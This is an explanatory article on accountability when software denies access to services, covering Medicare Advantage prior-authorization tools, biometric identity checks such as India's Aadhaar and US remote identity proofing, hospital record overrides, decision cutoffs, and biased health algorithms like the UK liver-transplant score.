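# Accountability when automated systems deny access to healthcare and other sensitive services

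## What an automated access decision is

An automated access decision is a decision, made or materially shaped by software, to grant, refuse, delay or cut a service. Health insurers use such software in deciding whether to pay for a treatment, governments in deciding who gets a benefit, lenders in granting credit, and online services in letting people into their accounts. The practice is already common in US health insurance. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), an overview from the health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that state insurance regulators surveyed 93 insurers in 16 states, and 84 percent of those that responded used AI or machine learning somewhere in their work. Accountability for these decisions means that someone has to give reasons for a refusal, correct it if it was wrong, and answer for the harm.

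### From hospital bed to appeal

Suppose a 78-year-old woman is in hospital after surgery on a broken hip. She no longer needs hospital care, but she cannot get to the bathroom alone, and her doctor wants to send her to a skilled nursing facility for a few weeks of nursing and physical therapy. She has a Medicare Advantage plan, a private health plan that provides US Medicare benefits under contract with the government. For 95 percent of Medicare Advantage enrollees, the plan requires prior authorization for a nursing-facility stay, which means the hospital must get the insurer's approval beforehand if the plan is to cover it (KFF, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care*, 2026).

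The insurer first checks her identity by matching her name, birth date and member number against its enrolment files. It also confirms that the plan covers this type of care and that the facility is in its network. If any of these checks fails, the insurer can deny the request before anyone has considered the condition of her hip.

Then the insurer or a contractor collects the medical facts. The contractor naviHealth handled half of all nursing-facility requests to 19 Medicare Advantage organisations in June 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). Hospital staff could type the patient's details into naviHealth's online portal or give them by phone to a coordinator, who worked through a set list of questions. Coordinators were instructed in 2022 not to guide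 callers or supply answers, according to documents in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). Any information the hospital leaves out is missing from every later step.

Software now applies a rule or calculates a score. Medicare's own rule for covering skilled nursing facility care is well suited to being programmed. The patient must need skilled nursing or rehabilitation, for instance for a condition that the hospital treated, according to RACmonitor's *Fighting Back Against Medicare Advantage SNF Denials*. Traditional Medicare also requires three days in hospital first, which a Medicare Advantage plan may waive. A rule like this gives a yes or no. A score, such as a 0.83 probability that a reviewer would approve the request, needs a cutoff, which someone at the insurer has to choose. Requests above the cutoff are approved at once, and the rest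 wait for a person to review them.

That person is typically a nurse, who either approves the request or passes the file to a physician. This counts as human review only if the reviewer has the authority to depart from the software's output. If the physician refuses the request, the plan sends the patient a notice that must tell her she can appeal. She appeals first to the plan. If the plan upholds its refusal, the case passes automatically to an independent reviewer under contract to the government. There are three further levels of appeal, the last before a federal judge. Few patients in her position get that far, and she is still in the hospital while she appeals.

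Audit comes last, often years after the decision, and shows how the system performs but does not help the person who was denied. For a 2022 audit, HHS OIG drew a stratified random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage organisations had issued in one week of June 2019, and had coding experts and physicians review the case files.

### The same patient under other coverage

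Under traditional Medicare, the federal programme for people aged 65 and over, the nursing facility would usually have admitted her and billed afterwards. The government pays providers directly and does most of its checking after it receives the claim. *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026), a guide from AcademyHealth, a society of health-services researchers, reports about one prior authorization decision a year for every 50 people in traditional Medicare, against nearly two per person in Medicare Advantage, where the total was about 53 million in 2024. Much of the difference comes from how Medicare Advantage insurers are paid. The government gives an insurer a fixed amount per member to cover everything traditional Medicare covers except hospice care, so the insurer keeps more of that money when it does not pay for a stay.

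Medicaid covers people with low incomes, and the federal government and the states share its cost. A state may pay providers directly or contract with private managed care plans. Most working-age Americans have coverage through an employer. Most covered workers are in self-funded plans, in which the employer pays for care and typically hires an insurer to process claims. Federal law exempts self-funded private employer plans from most state insurance rules, so a state law on AI in claims review may not apply to them. People without job-based coverage can buy a plan on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. Members of employer and marketplace plans can appeal a refusal to a body independent of the plan, a process called external review, though not every kind of refusal qualifies.

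Insurers in all these markets carry out utilization review, which checks whether care is medically necessary. This review is called prior authorization when it happens before treatment, concurrent review during treatment, and retrospective review afterward. Under concurrent review, a plan that has approved the woman's nursing-facility stay can still end coverage in the second week.

### Rules, predictions and language models

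People tend to call all the software in this sequence AI, but different kinds fail in different ways. The oldest kind is the fixed rule, a chain of if-then statements written by a person. *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, found that states and health plans reported this kind most often. A fixed rule gives the same answer for the same inputs, and an engineer can trace a wrong answer to a line of code. It also repeats any mistake for everyone it is applied to. One patient advocate told MACPAC that a coding error in a state's algorithm had led to denials of care for large numbers of people.

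In statistical prediction, developers give a program many old requests along with what happened to them, and the program calculates the likely outcome for a new one. It matters which outcome the developers chose. CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, described to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations a model that approves requests "with a high probability of approval based on historical experience", so the model predicts what CVS would have decided anyway. NaviHealth's program nH Predict estimated a patient's needs from the experience of similar patients, and one document from 2019 appears to show a projection of 16.6 days of care. UnitedHealthcare, a sister company of naviHealth, says the program did not decide admissions. Neither a probability of approval nor a projected length of care establishes whether a patient meets Medicare's coverage criteria, which is the legal question.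 Where the old decisions were wrong, a model trained on them will repeat the errors. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk as treating past denials as true signals of what was appropriate.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, take in free text and produce more of it. State Medicaid agencies told MACPAC they use generative AI to turn loosely written requests into structured data, make faxed pages searchable and summarise reviewers' notes when a patient appeals. The danger is that a summary omits a recent fall or includes one that never happened, and the reader has no particular reason to check the chart. An insurer can also use all three methods in sequence, with a language model extracting facts from the record, a rule checking them and a predictive model sorting the remaining cases.

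People disagree about whether regulators should treat these systems alike. Some of the people MACPAC interviewed feared that a loose definition of AI would lead to overregulation of basic clinical algorithms. Advocates for patients and providers wanted the definition to include rules-based algorithms because regulators could otherwise miss their risks. The coding error above supports the advocates' position.

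### How a tool that never refuses anyone changes who is refused

Software can decide alone, recommend a decision to a person, or choose which cases a person examines. US health plans and Medicaid agencies mostly report that their software decides alone only when it approves a request. The organisations that told MACPAC about automated decisions all described tools that approve a request or refer it to a clinician. One state did report automatic denials for administrative reasons, such as an incomplete form, with instructions for the provider to resubmit. These are the organisations' own descriptions, but there is no strong reason to doubt them as statements of formal policy.

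The policy determines who signs a refusal, but not which patients are more likely to receive one. In a hypothetical example, two hospitals with equally sick patients each send an insurer 1,000 requests. The first sends tidy electronic records, and the software approves 800 of its requests immediately. The second sends faxes, and the software approves 200. Human reviewers then refuse one in five of the remaining requests from each hospital, which results in 40 refusals for the first and 160 for the second. Patients at the second hospital are therefore four times as likely to be refused, even though the software refused nobody and the reviewers treated both hospitals alike. Patients whom the reviewers approve also have to wait for that decision.

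Something like this may have happened in a test at UnitedHealthcare in early 2021. The company's model sorted requests into "auto approved" and "force pended", which meant staff had to review them. It weighed factors including how often the insurer already denied the service and how much money an automatic approval would save in reviewers' time. Committee minutes obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations record faster handling and a higher denial rate, although clinicians still made the denials. The company said reviewers had found contrary evidence that the original review missed. That may be true, and some of the extra denials may have been correct, but we can't tell from the rate alone whether reviewers got better at detecting unjustified requests or scrutinized people who were entitled to the care more closely.

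Recommendations influence the reviewer more directly. Mello and colleagues worry that a tool that assembles the evidence and writes the summary gives the physician an idea of the right answer before she has opened the file. The tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking is called automation bias.

### The case for automating

The argument for automation is strong in places, especially on speed. Insurers approve most requests, so a program that recognises the clear ones can spare patients a delay and leave reviewers more time for the hard ones. MACPAC notes that UnitedHealth Group has reported median approval times as short as 29 seconds in some cases. In one case study, generative AI cut the time to draft a request letter for orthopaedic surgery from an hour or two to ten minutes. Doctors in an American Medical Association survey reported 39 requests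 per physician per week, taking 13 hours of physician and staff time.

Software could also make decisions more consistent within a company, because a fixed rule treats similar requests the same way whenever they arrive. Automation inside one company would not reduce differences between companies. The 19 organisations in the HHS OIG review denied between 0.4 and 23 percent of nursing-facility requests, though all of them owe their members the same basic Medicare benefits. Different patients may account for some of that spread.

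Review can also prevent spending on care that patients do not need or never received. The best evidence AcademyHealth cites comes from Medicare's drug benefit, where the government randomly assigns low-income members to default plans, some of which restrict a given drug. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues found that members who faced a restriction were 26.8 percent less likely to fill the prescription, and that restrictions saved about $96 per person per year for roughly $10 in paperwork. When Medicare began requiring prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides, a service with a record of improper use, spending on the rides fell 77 percent, and researchers who followed 1.7 million beneficiaries detected no harm to health or access. Without such review, traditional Medicare's yearly spending on skin substitutes, a type of wound covering, rose from about $250 million in 2019 to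 more than $10 billion by 2024. Medicare Advantage insurers, which restricted these products, spent about 93 percent less on them for similar patients. Data analysis at the Justice Department also caught a scheme to bill Medicare $10.6 billion for catheters.

Most of this evidence supports review itself, however, which does not require software. It also comes from reviewing narrow sets of services with known overuse, not from blanket requirements covering thousands of services. According to MACPAC, no study has yet compared rates of denial, or of wrongful denial, with and without automation. Automation clearly makes review cheaper, and AcademyHealth expects this to lead to more review, which could be good or bad depending on the services targeted.

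### Four outcomes and who pays for them

Every request ends in one of four ways. A correct approval gives the service to someone entitled to it, and her only burden is the wait. A correct denial refuses someone who was not entitled to the service, which saves the insurer money and leaves the patient and her doctor to find an alternative. A false approval gives the service to someone who was not entitled to it, and a false denial refuses someone who was.

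The insurer pays for a false approval at first, then passes some of the cost to members and taxpayers through higher premiums and reduced benefits. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations calculated that in 2022 traditional Medicare paid an average of about $14,650 for a nursing-facility stay and $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits. Medicare Advantage plans negotiate their own prices, but the difference gives a rough idea of what an insurer saves by sending the woman with the broken hip home instead of to a nursing facility.

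If that decision is a false denial, she can pay for the facility herself, go without, or appeal and wait. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, and many Medicare Advantage members are charged for each extra day in hospital. Her family may take on the nursing, and the hospital's staff spend time on the appeal. The insurer loses little unless she wins. Tightening a cutoff, which the insurer usually sets, therefore shifts burdens from the insurer to patients and providers as well as trading false approvals for false denials.

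### Why false denials are harder to see

An insurer that wrongly approves a treatment has a record of the payment and a motive to look for the mistake. A wrongly denied treatment doesn't happen, and the mistake usually comes to light only if the patient appeals. Patients and providers appealed just 18 percent of the nursing-facility denials that HHS OIG examined, and plans reversed 95 percent of the denials that were appealed. That reversal rate should not be applied to uncontested denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. KFF adds that a plan may reverse a denial simply to keep the case from the independent reviewer, whose disagreement would hurt the plan's public quality rating. Auditing randomly chosen denials avoids both problems, but such audits are rare.

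Insurers' tests of their software can also hide false denials. In 2019, CVS tested a model for approving inpatient admissions on past Medicare Advantage requests, using two cutoffs. The test counted an approval as a "Mistake" if CVS staff thought the request should have been denied. The stricter cutoff produced a mistake rate of 1.5 percent and a net saving of about $3.6 million. The looser one approved more people, with a mistake rate of 2.1 percent and a net loss of more than $400,000. If the staff had been wrong about a patient and the model had been right, the test would still have counted her approval as a mistake and included its cost. The model could only approve or refer requests, so it issued no denials, and the test had no false denials to count.

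Some patients never get a decision because their doctors expect a refusal, or have offices that cannot keep up with the paperwork, and so do not send the request. AcademyHealth considers this the largest effect of prior authorization, and it leaves no denial or appeal to examine. In the Medicare drug study, about half of the patients steered away from a drug by a restriction took no drug in its place, though nobody has measured how many of them needed one.

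## Identity checks and access to medical records

People who cannot prove who they are can lose a service before anyone considers whether they are entitled to it. Like the treatment requests that doctors never send, these losses often leave no refusal on record, because a claimant who cannot get past a login page or a fingerprint reader may never file a claim. Hospital staff can be locked out too, and a doctor who cannot open a patient's record may treat her without knowing her allergies. In an emergency, however, most record systems let the doctor in and check later.

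### How a biometric match works

A biometric check compares a measurement of someone's body with one already on file. A reader or camera captures an image, and software reduces it to a template, a set of numbers describing, for instance, where the ridges of a fingerprint end or split. The software then calculates a score for how similar the new template is to the stored one. Two captures of the same finger are never identical, because the skin may be drier or the person may press harder, so the operator has to choose a threshold above which a score counts as a match.

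In a false match, the system accepts an impostor, and in a false non-match, it rejects the right person. Raising the match threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Reducing both requires better sensors or software. A false non-match leads to a false denial when the person has no other way to prove her identity.

Suppose a million people with valid claims have to pass a fingerprint check every month, and the false non-match rate is 2 percent. The system turns away 20,000 of them each month. A second attempt would reduce that to 400 if failures were random, but they tend to recur in the same people, such as labourers with worn fingertips. If 10,000 of the 20,000 have prints that never match, a second attempt still leaves about 10,200 people without access. If a clerk can accept another document from 95 percent of those 10,200, about 510 remain. If the clerk is in a distant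 office that only half of the 10,200 can reach, about 5,400 remain.

The 2 percent figure also doesn't show how the harm is spread over time. If failures are random and there are no second attempts, about 215,000 people miss at least one month's benefit in a year, but if the same people fail every month, 20,000 people get nothing all year.

### Fingerprints and food rations in India

India's Aadhaar, the world's largest biometric identity system, gives residents a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints, irises and face. The best evidence on making Aadhaar checks compulsory comes from a subsidised grain programme in the state of Jharkhand. Households buy the grain at local ration shops, where dealers can steal some of it by recording sales that never took place. A fingerprint requirement should make this harder. The state introduced the requirement earlier in a randomly chosen subset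 of 132 sub-districts. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) compares households there with households still using the old system.

The requirement by itself did not reduce leakage, meaning grain that the government supplies but households never receive. It made buying grain slightly more costly for the average household. Households that had not previously registered an Aadhaar number lost about 10 percent of their benefits.

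Corruption fell later, when the state began using the electronic sales records to decide how much grain to send each shop. Officials sent less to dealers who, according to the records, still had stock from earlier months. Some dealers had already sold that stock illegally and could not make up the difference, so their customers went short. Leakage fell a great deal in this period, and so did the benefits households received. At some point during the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access.

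Critics led by the economist Jean Drèze argued in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that summaries of the study wrongly implied that an experiment had shown biometric checks cut leakage. They were right about the experiment, because the fall in leakage coincided with the later reform, which the state did not randomise. The reform also suggests that some of the harm was avoidable, since the state could have written off the old missing stock before it started reducing deliveries.

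Evidence on Aadhaar today is much weaker. In 2018 the head of the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs the system, told the Supreme Court that 12 percent of authentications for government services failed, according to Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent*. That figure excluded people who succeeded on another try the same day. A more recent estimate, in Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis*, is that 20.3 million of 312 million monthly biometric checks fail, or 6.5 percent. This estimate should be treated with caution, because the same article reports roughly 96 million biometric checks a day, or almost 3 billion a month. A failed check also doesn't necessarily mean a lost ration, because the person may succeed with another method.

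India's Aadhaar Act forbids agencies to deny benefits because authentication failed and requires them to offer another means of identification, according to the electronics ministry's statement to parliament, *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026). The same statement says UIDAI keeps no information about the purpose of each check, so it cannot tell a failed attempt to collect food from a failed attempt to get a phone contract. When a member of parliament asked whether anyone had surveyed wrongful rejections, the ministry's reply, *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards* (2025), listed alternative methods such as one-time passwords and face matching but cited no survey. India's state auditor, the CAG, found in 2021 that UIDAI had no system for analysing why authentications failed.

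The gap is clearest in a nutrition programme for young children and mothers, which made face matching compulsory for take-home rations in July 2025. By June 2026, 97.87 percent of eligible beneficiaries had completed it, leaving 932,322 who had not. Some of them may have received their food another way, and some may not have tried to collect it. South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026) reports that two members of parliament asked how many people the programme had delayed or refused because of the technology, and the responsible ministry did not say. The matching rate was 99.94 percent in Karnataka, 90.91 percent in Kerala and 74.99 percent in Arunachal Pradesh. Differences that large suggest that local administration and connectivity matter as well as the quality of the matching software.

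A parliamentary committee reported in July 2026 that the ration system still has recurring problems with poor network connections and with biometric failures among elderly people and manual labourers. According to Joseph's summary of the report in *Modernisation of Public Distribution System* (2026), the committee also credited the removal of 68 million ration cards between 2013 and 2025 with improving the targeting of the subsidy. Some of those removals were probably mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites earlier research in Jharkhand that found genuine beneficiaries among people whose cards the state had cancelled. It recommends a compulsory fallback and a complaints body with the authority to override the system.

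Recent Indian policy has both tightened and relaxed identity requirements. Burt (2026), in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory*, reported that people would need Aadhaar biometrics to buy subsidised cooking gas from 1 October. Two weeks after that date, the social justice ministry issued a notification allowing people to receive scheme benefits without Aadhaar, according to Patrika's *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* (2026). A minister then proposed identifying welfare recipients by their voter ID numbers as well as biometrics, though Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026) found no formal order by mid-November. Adding a second credential can reduce wrongful exclusions if people may use either one, but can increase them if people must use both. If two independent checks each wrongly reject 2 percent of people,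 accepting either one excludes 0.04 percent, while requiring both excludes almost 4 percent.

### Face checks for US benefits and accounts

In the United States, remote identity proofing (establishing who an applicant is without meeting them) often involves a photograph of a driver's licence and a selfie. Software checks that the document looks genuine, that the selfie shows a live person and that the faces match. A genuine applicant can fail any of these checks, for example because of bad light.

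The General Services Administration (GSA), a federal agency, tested five commercial remote identity verification products on 3,991 people, who used their own phones at home. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports that one product wrongly rejected 10.5 percent of participants, three rejected between 14.3 and 15.8 percent, and the fifth rejected 53.1 percent. Participants did not learn whether they had passed, so these figures don't account for people who would have noticed a failure and succeeded on a second try. But the analysis excluded people who gave up partway through, and they may have found the technology harder to use. The published results also don't include how often each product accepted fraudsters, so a low rejection rate could partly reflect a lax check.

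One product rejected 15.8 percent of participants overall, but it rejected Black participants and those with the darkest skin tones at rates above 21.3 percent, the researchers' upper limit for chance variation in that product's results. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants at an unusually low rate. The other three, including the one that rejected half of all users, showed no statistically clear differences by race, skin tone, age or gender, but that is a weak assurance. For one of the three, the limits ran from 6.4 to 22.2 percent, so it could have rejected one group three times as often as another without exceeding them.

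GSA runs Login.gov, a shared sign-in service for federal websites. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reported that GSA had said it would not add facial recognition over equity concerns, but then began adding face matching to meet federal identity standards.

A test that compares results only by race and age can miss problems affecting other groups, such as blind people. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, interviewed 16 blind and low-vision people and analysed 219 Reddit posts about identity checks for government services. Applicants who could not line up a selfie or photograph a document often had to ask someone else for help, which could mean sharing their Social Security number. The sample is too small and selective to estimate a failure rate, but the mechanism is obvious enough that a large sample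 is hardly needed to establish it.

Alternatives can fail these applicants too. In early 2025, while it was closing offices and cutting staff, the Social Security Administration announced that many people who could not complete its online check would have to visit an office. In 35 states, more than a tenth of older people would have had to travel over 45 miles to the nearest office. After protests, the agency exempted applications for disability benefits, Supplemental Security Income and Medicare.

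### What the federal identity guidelines require

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the federal identity standards. White House policy has required federal agencies to use them since 2019, and NIST published the fourth revision, SP 800-63-4, in July 2025. State agencies that run food aid and Medicaid can use a related planning tool, which Digital Government Hub describes as voluntary.

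The identity proofing part of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allows several alternatives to automated face matching. An applicant can return a code sent to a validated address or phone, report the amount of a small deposit made to her bank account, or have a trained employee compare her face with her identity document. NIST no longer lets providers verify people by asking personal questions, such as a previous address. Providers must also check every applicant against death records, which will block a living person who is wrongly listed as dead.

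NIST requires providers to have a procedure for applicants to resolve problems caused by fraud checks, and to document how they handle errors and applicants who lack the usual documents. After someone fails a fraud check in an automated remote process, the provider "should" offer a trusted referee, a trained person who can weigh the circumstances of an unusual case. NIST uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements, so a provider could comply with this rule by offering a complaints procedure but no referee who could grant the applicant access.

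Providers must monitor how well their fraud checks work, and agencies must review the checks periodically and adjust the thresholds. The monitoring's stated purpose is to keep the checks effective against fraud, so a provider could meet that duty by counting the fraud it caught. NIST's *Change Log* says the new revision also adds performance metrics for continuous evaluation. The most useful number would be the share of genuine applicants who fail. A provider can't get this from its own logs, because it doesn't know which of the people it rejected were genuine. It could get a decent estimate by choosing rejected applicants at random and helping them prove their identity another way.

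### Clinicians and patient records

Hospitals usually begin with role-based permissions. An administrator assigns each employee a role, such as ward nurse or billing clerk, which determines the records and functions that person can use. This system is easy to explain and audit, but it fits hospital work badly because nurses cover other wards and patients are moved at night.

Some systems also score each login for risk. Software checks the device, location, time and recent behaviour, then accepts the password, asks for a second proof of identity or blocks the attempt. As with fingerprints, there is a trade-off between keeping intruders out and letting legitimate users in. A doctor using an unfamiliar computer at 3 a.m. looks much like a thief with her password, yet she may need the record more urgently than any other doctor.

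Most electronic record systems have an emergency override, known as "break-the-glass". The doctor states a reason and gets access at once, the system logs what she opened, and someone reviews the access afterwards. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes all of these as standard features. The override is safe only if the review happens, and reviewing becomes impractical when overrides are common.

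In one older Norwegian study, staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records by overriding the normal permissions and authorising themselves, according to *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*. The 12,298 employees who did so were about 45 percent of all users. So many overrides can't all have been emergencies, and it is more likely that the normal permissions were too narrow for ordinary care. Reviewing one override for each of those 50,000 records, at five minutes each, would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. These figures are old and come from one country, so they may not describe a hospital today.

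Overrides of access limits on medical records are roughly comparable to those on hospital medicine cabinets, which let nurses take a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a 2025 review, found many studies in which staff used the override when nothing was urgent. The causes included queues and confusion about which overrides the hospital allowed, and one suggested remedy was for doctors to prescribe sooner. Addressing the causes of routine overrides might also work for records. If a hospital widens permissions where overrides are routine, its reviewers have fewer to check, mainly the unusual ones.

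Machine learning could help with that list, for example by flagging an employee who opens the record of a neighbour she has never treated. But like a model trained on an insurer's past denials, such a program can learn from bad examples, and where staff override the controls all day it may classify overrides as normal. No evaluation from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured, in a working hospital, how much improper access these programs catch or how many clinicians they wrongly block. Until one does, hospitals would be safer using them to choose cases for audit than to refuse access, because a mistaken block can leave a doctor without the record during an emergency, while checking a mistaken flag takes a reviewer a few minutes.

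### When to refuse first and when to check afterwards

A failed identity check is often weak evidence of fraud. Suppose that 10,000 impostors join the million genuine claimants in the earlier example, and the fingerprint check catches nearly all of them. After one attempt, it turns away about 30,000 people, of whom 20,000 are genuine. If denying a household its ration does more harm than giving one to an impostor, the shop should serve everyone who fails the check and investigate later.

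This reasoning assumes that the number of impostors stays the same once people know about the override, but it may rise. In the ration system, the dealer is also a potential thief. He would operate the override himself and could report false fingerprint failures as easily as he once recorded false sales. Allowing access first is therefore safe only if someone other than the dealer checks a sample of the overrides, perhaps by visiting the households.

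Hospitals are well suited to a system that grants access first and audits it later, because the person asking is an employee whom the hospital can identify and discipline, and because a delay can kill the patient. But an audit cannot undo a disclosure. If a woman's violent former husband works at the hospital, she gains little from learning a month later that he has read her new address, so she has good reason to want a stricter rule for access to her record.

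Refusing a request until the applicant proves her identity is safer when a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, the applicant could be anyone, and a genuine applicant can wait without much harm. These conditions apply to a request to send a pension to a new bank account, but not to a request to keep receiving the pension. An agency that doubts someone's identity can keep paying into her existing account while it investigates, and refuse to redirect the money until it has finished.

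## How scores, cutoffs and language models produce false denials

An applicant who has proved her identity must still show that she is entitled to the service. When software scores requests, a strict cutoff produces false denials even if the scoring method is good. If the score measures the wrong thing or leaves out important facts, a lenient cutoff does little to prevent them.

### Choosing a cutoff

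Suppose a program estimates p, the probability that a patient is not entitled to the treatment she has requested. If the insurer refuses, it makes a mistake only if she was entitled, which has probability 1 − p. If a false denial costs C_fd, the expected cost of refusing is (1 − p) × C_fd. If the insurer approves, it makes a mistake with probability p, so if a false approval costs C_fa, the expected cost of approving is p × C_fa. Refusing is the cheaper choice only if p × C_fa is greater than (1 − p) × C_fd, which rearranges to:

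p > C_fd / (C_fd + C_fa)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same rule in general form and credits it to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If a false denial and a false approval are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.5. If a false denial is nine times as bad, the cutoff is 0.9, so the insurer should refuse only when it is at least 90 percent sure.

The cutoff depends heavily on whose costs go into the formula. Suppose that wrongly approving a nursing-facility stay costs the insurer $10,000, while wrongly refusing one does $30,000 worth of harm to the patient and costs the insurer $1,000 in handling complaints and appeals. If everyone's costs count, the cutoff for refusal is a probability of 31,000 / 41,000, or about 0.76, that the patient is not entitled to the stay. If the insurer counts only its own costs, the cutoff falls to 1,000 / 11,000, or about 0.09,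 and it would refuse a patient who had a 90 percent chance of being entitled. An analyst who wishes patients no harm will still end up near 0.09 by tuning the cutoff to minimise the company's losses, because those exclude the patient's losses.

Real insurers have other reasons to be careful, such as regulation and the risk of losing members, so their cutoff would probably be higher than this. A regulator could close the gap by making insurers pay $30,000 for each false denial. But if only one false denial in ten were discovered, the penalty would have to be $300,000 to have the same effect.

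The formula assumes that p is accurate, meaning that about 80 percent of requests with a score of 0.8 are unjustified. The cutoff also depends on how serious a wrong denial and a wrong approval would be, so an insurer shouldn't use the same one for chemotherapy and for a wheelchair cushion.

Most insurers can also send the request to a person. Suppose a review costs $100, including the patient's wait, and the reviewer is always right. If we count everyone's costs as before, automatic approval is cheaper than review when p is below 1 percent, and automatic refusal is cheaper only when p is above 99.7 percent. Real reviewers make mistakes, which weakens the case for review somewhat, but very few programs could justify refusing patients without human review by this standard.

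### Why an accurate program can be wrong about most refusals

An insurer might use software to screen 10,000 requests, of which 500 are unjustified. Suppose the software catches 90 percent of the unjustified requests, which is 450, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 9,500 justified ones, which is 475. If the insurer refuses every flagged request, 475 of its 925 refusals, or 51 percent, are false denials. The vendor could still truthfully advertise the software as about 95 percent accurate, because it sorts 9,475 of the 10,000 requests correctly.

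This happens because unjustified requests are rare in the example. If 2,000 of the 10,000 were unjustified, the same software would produce 1,800 correct denials and 400 false ones, so only 18 percent of denials would be wrong. A program may therefore do well when an insurer tests it on a treatment with a record of overuse, then do much worse when the insurer extends it to treatments that doctors rarely request without good reason.

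Improving the software helps less than one might expect. To reduce false denials to a tenth of all refusals in the original example, while still catching 450 unjustified requests, the developers would have to cut the rate of wrong flags from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent.

A flagged request in that example has a 0.49 probability of being unjustified. The insurer should not refuse it on the flag alone, because the cutoff for refusal is 0.76 when the patient's losses are included. An insurer that considered only its own finances would refuse it, because its cutoff would be 0.09.

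### When the score predicts the wrong thing

The best-known case of a wrong target comes from software that many US health systems use to choose patients for programmes that give extra help with complex health needs. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used example with the records of about 43,500 White and 6,100 Black patients at an academic hospital. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that prediction as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill White patients, and they received lower scores.

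Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic referral, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic conditions than White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, a result that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites. The program formally refused nobody, so the patients it passed over had no reason to suspect they had missed an offer of help.

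An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem, because the program predicted costs equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out. Obermeyer's team then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, and the disparity fell by 84 percent. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the corrected version as both fairer and more accurate, and cautions that the original findings concern one algorithm at one medical centre. The size of the gap may well differ elsewhere, but the same mechanism should operate wherever people with the same needs have had unequal access to care and a developer uses spending to measure need.

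Later researchers have tried to catch such errors before deployment. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has developers ask whether what they predict is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. The follow-up study on racial bias compared chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs as possible targets, and needed data on only 1,024 patients, 3 percent of what was available, to identify which produced the least bias. A health system could therefore run this kind of check before it buys the software.

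### The UK liver-transplant score

A target can also be wrong because it covers too short a period. Since March 2018 the UK has used a Transplant Benefit Score to decide who is offered most livers from donors who have died of brain injury. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe the calculation in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* When a liver becomes available, the program uses 28 facts about the donor and each patient to predict how long the patient would live with that liver and how long without a transplant. The difference is the patient's score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

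The predictions cover only the next five years because the developers had data available for that period. Suppose that, within that period, a 30-year-old would live for 3.5 years without a transplant and 4.5 with one, while a 60-year-old would live for 2 years without and 4.5 with. The younger patient scores 1 and the older patient 2.5, even if the transplant would eventually give the younger one 30 more years of life and the older one 12. A patient group warned the health service about this in 2015, three years before the scheme began.

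Most kinds of patient do about equally well in the five years after a transplant, so the score mainly ranks people by how soon they would die without one. Giving livers to the patients in most immediate danger is a defensible policy, but the scheme's stated aim was to maximise the years of life gained. Doctors and patients who trusted that description would have expected it to favour younger patients.

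BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than those over 60. Waiting times alone don't prove unfairness, since younger patients may be able to wait more safely. A 2024 modelling study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* is stronger evidence. As quoted in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from patient charities, the study found that the score predicted more benefit for some older patients who were too well to meet the minimum criteria for the waiting list than for many younger patients with severe disease. Sarah Meredith, one of the younger patients, learned of the score by accident, then found out that her doctors could not override it and she could not appeal.

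The score also handled cancer badly. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) reported that, all else equal, the program predicted longer survival on the waiting list for patients with cancer than for patients without it. Its developers had built separate models for the two groups from different sources of data, so the error was hard to spot in either model alone. For most of the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. Some clinicians have defended part of this pattern. According to a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, Raj and colleagues replied in *The Lancet* that young people with cancer have more stable livers and often do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns.

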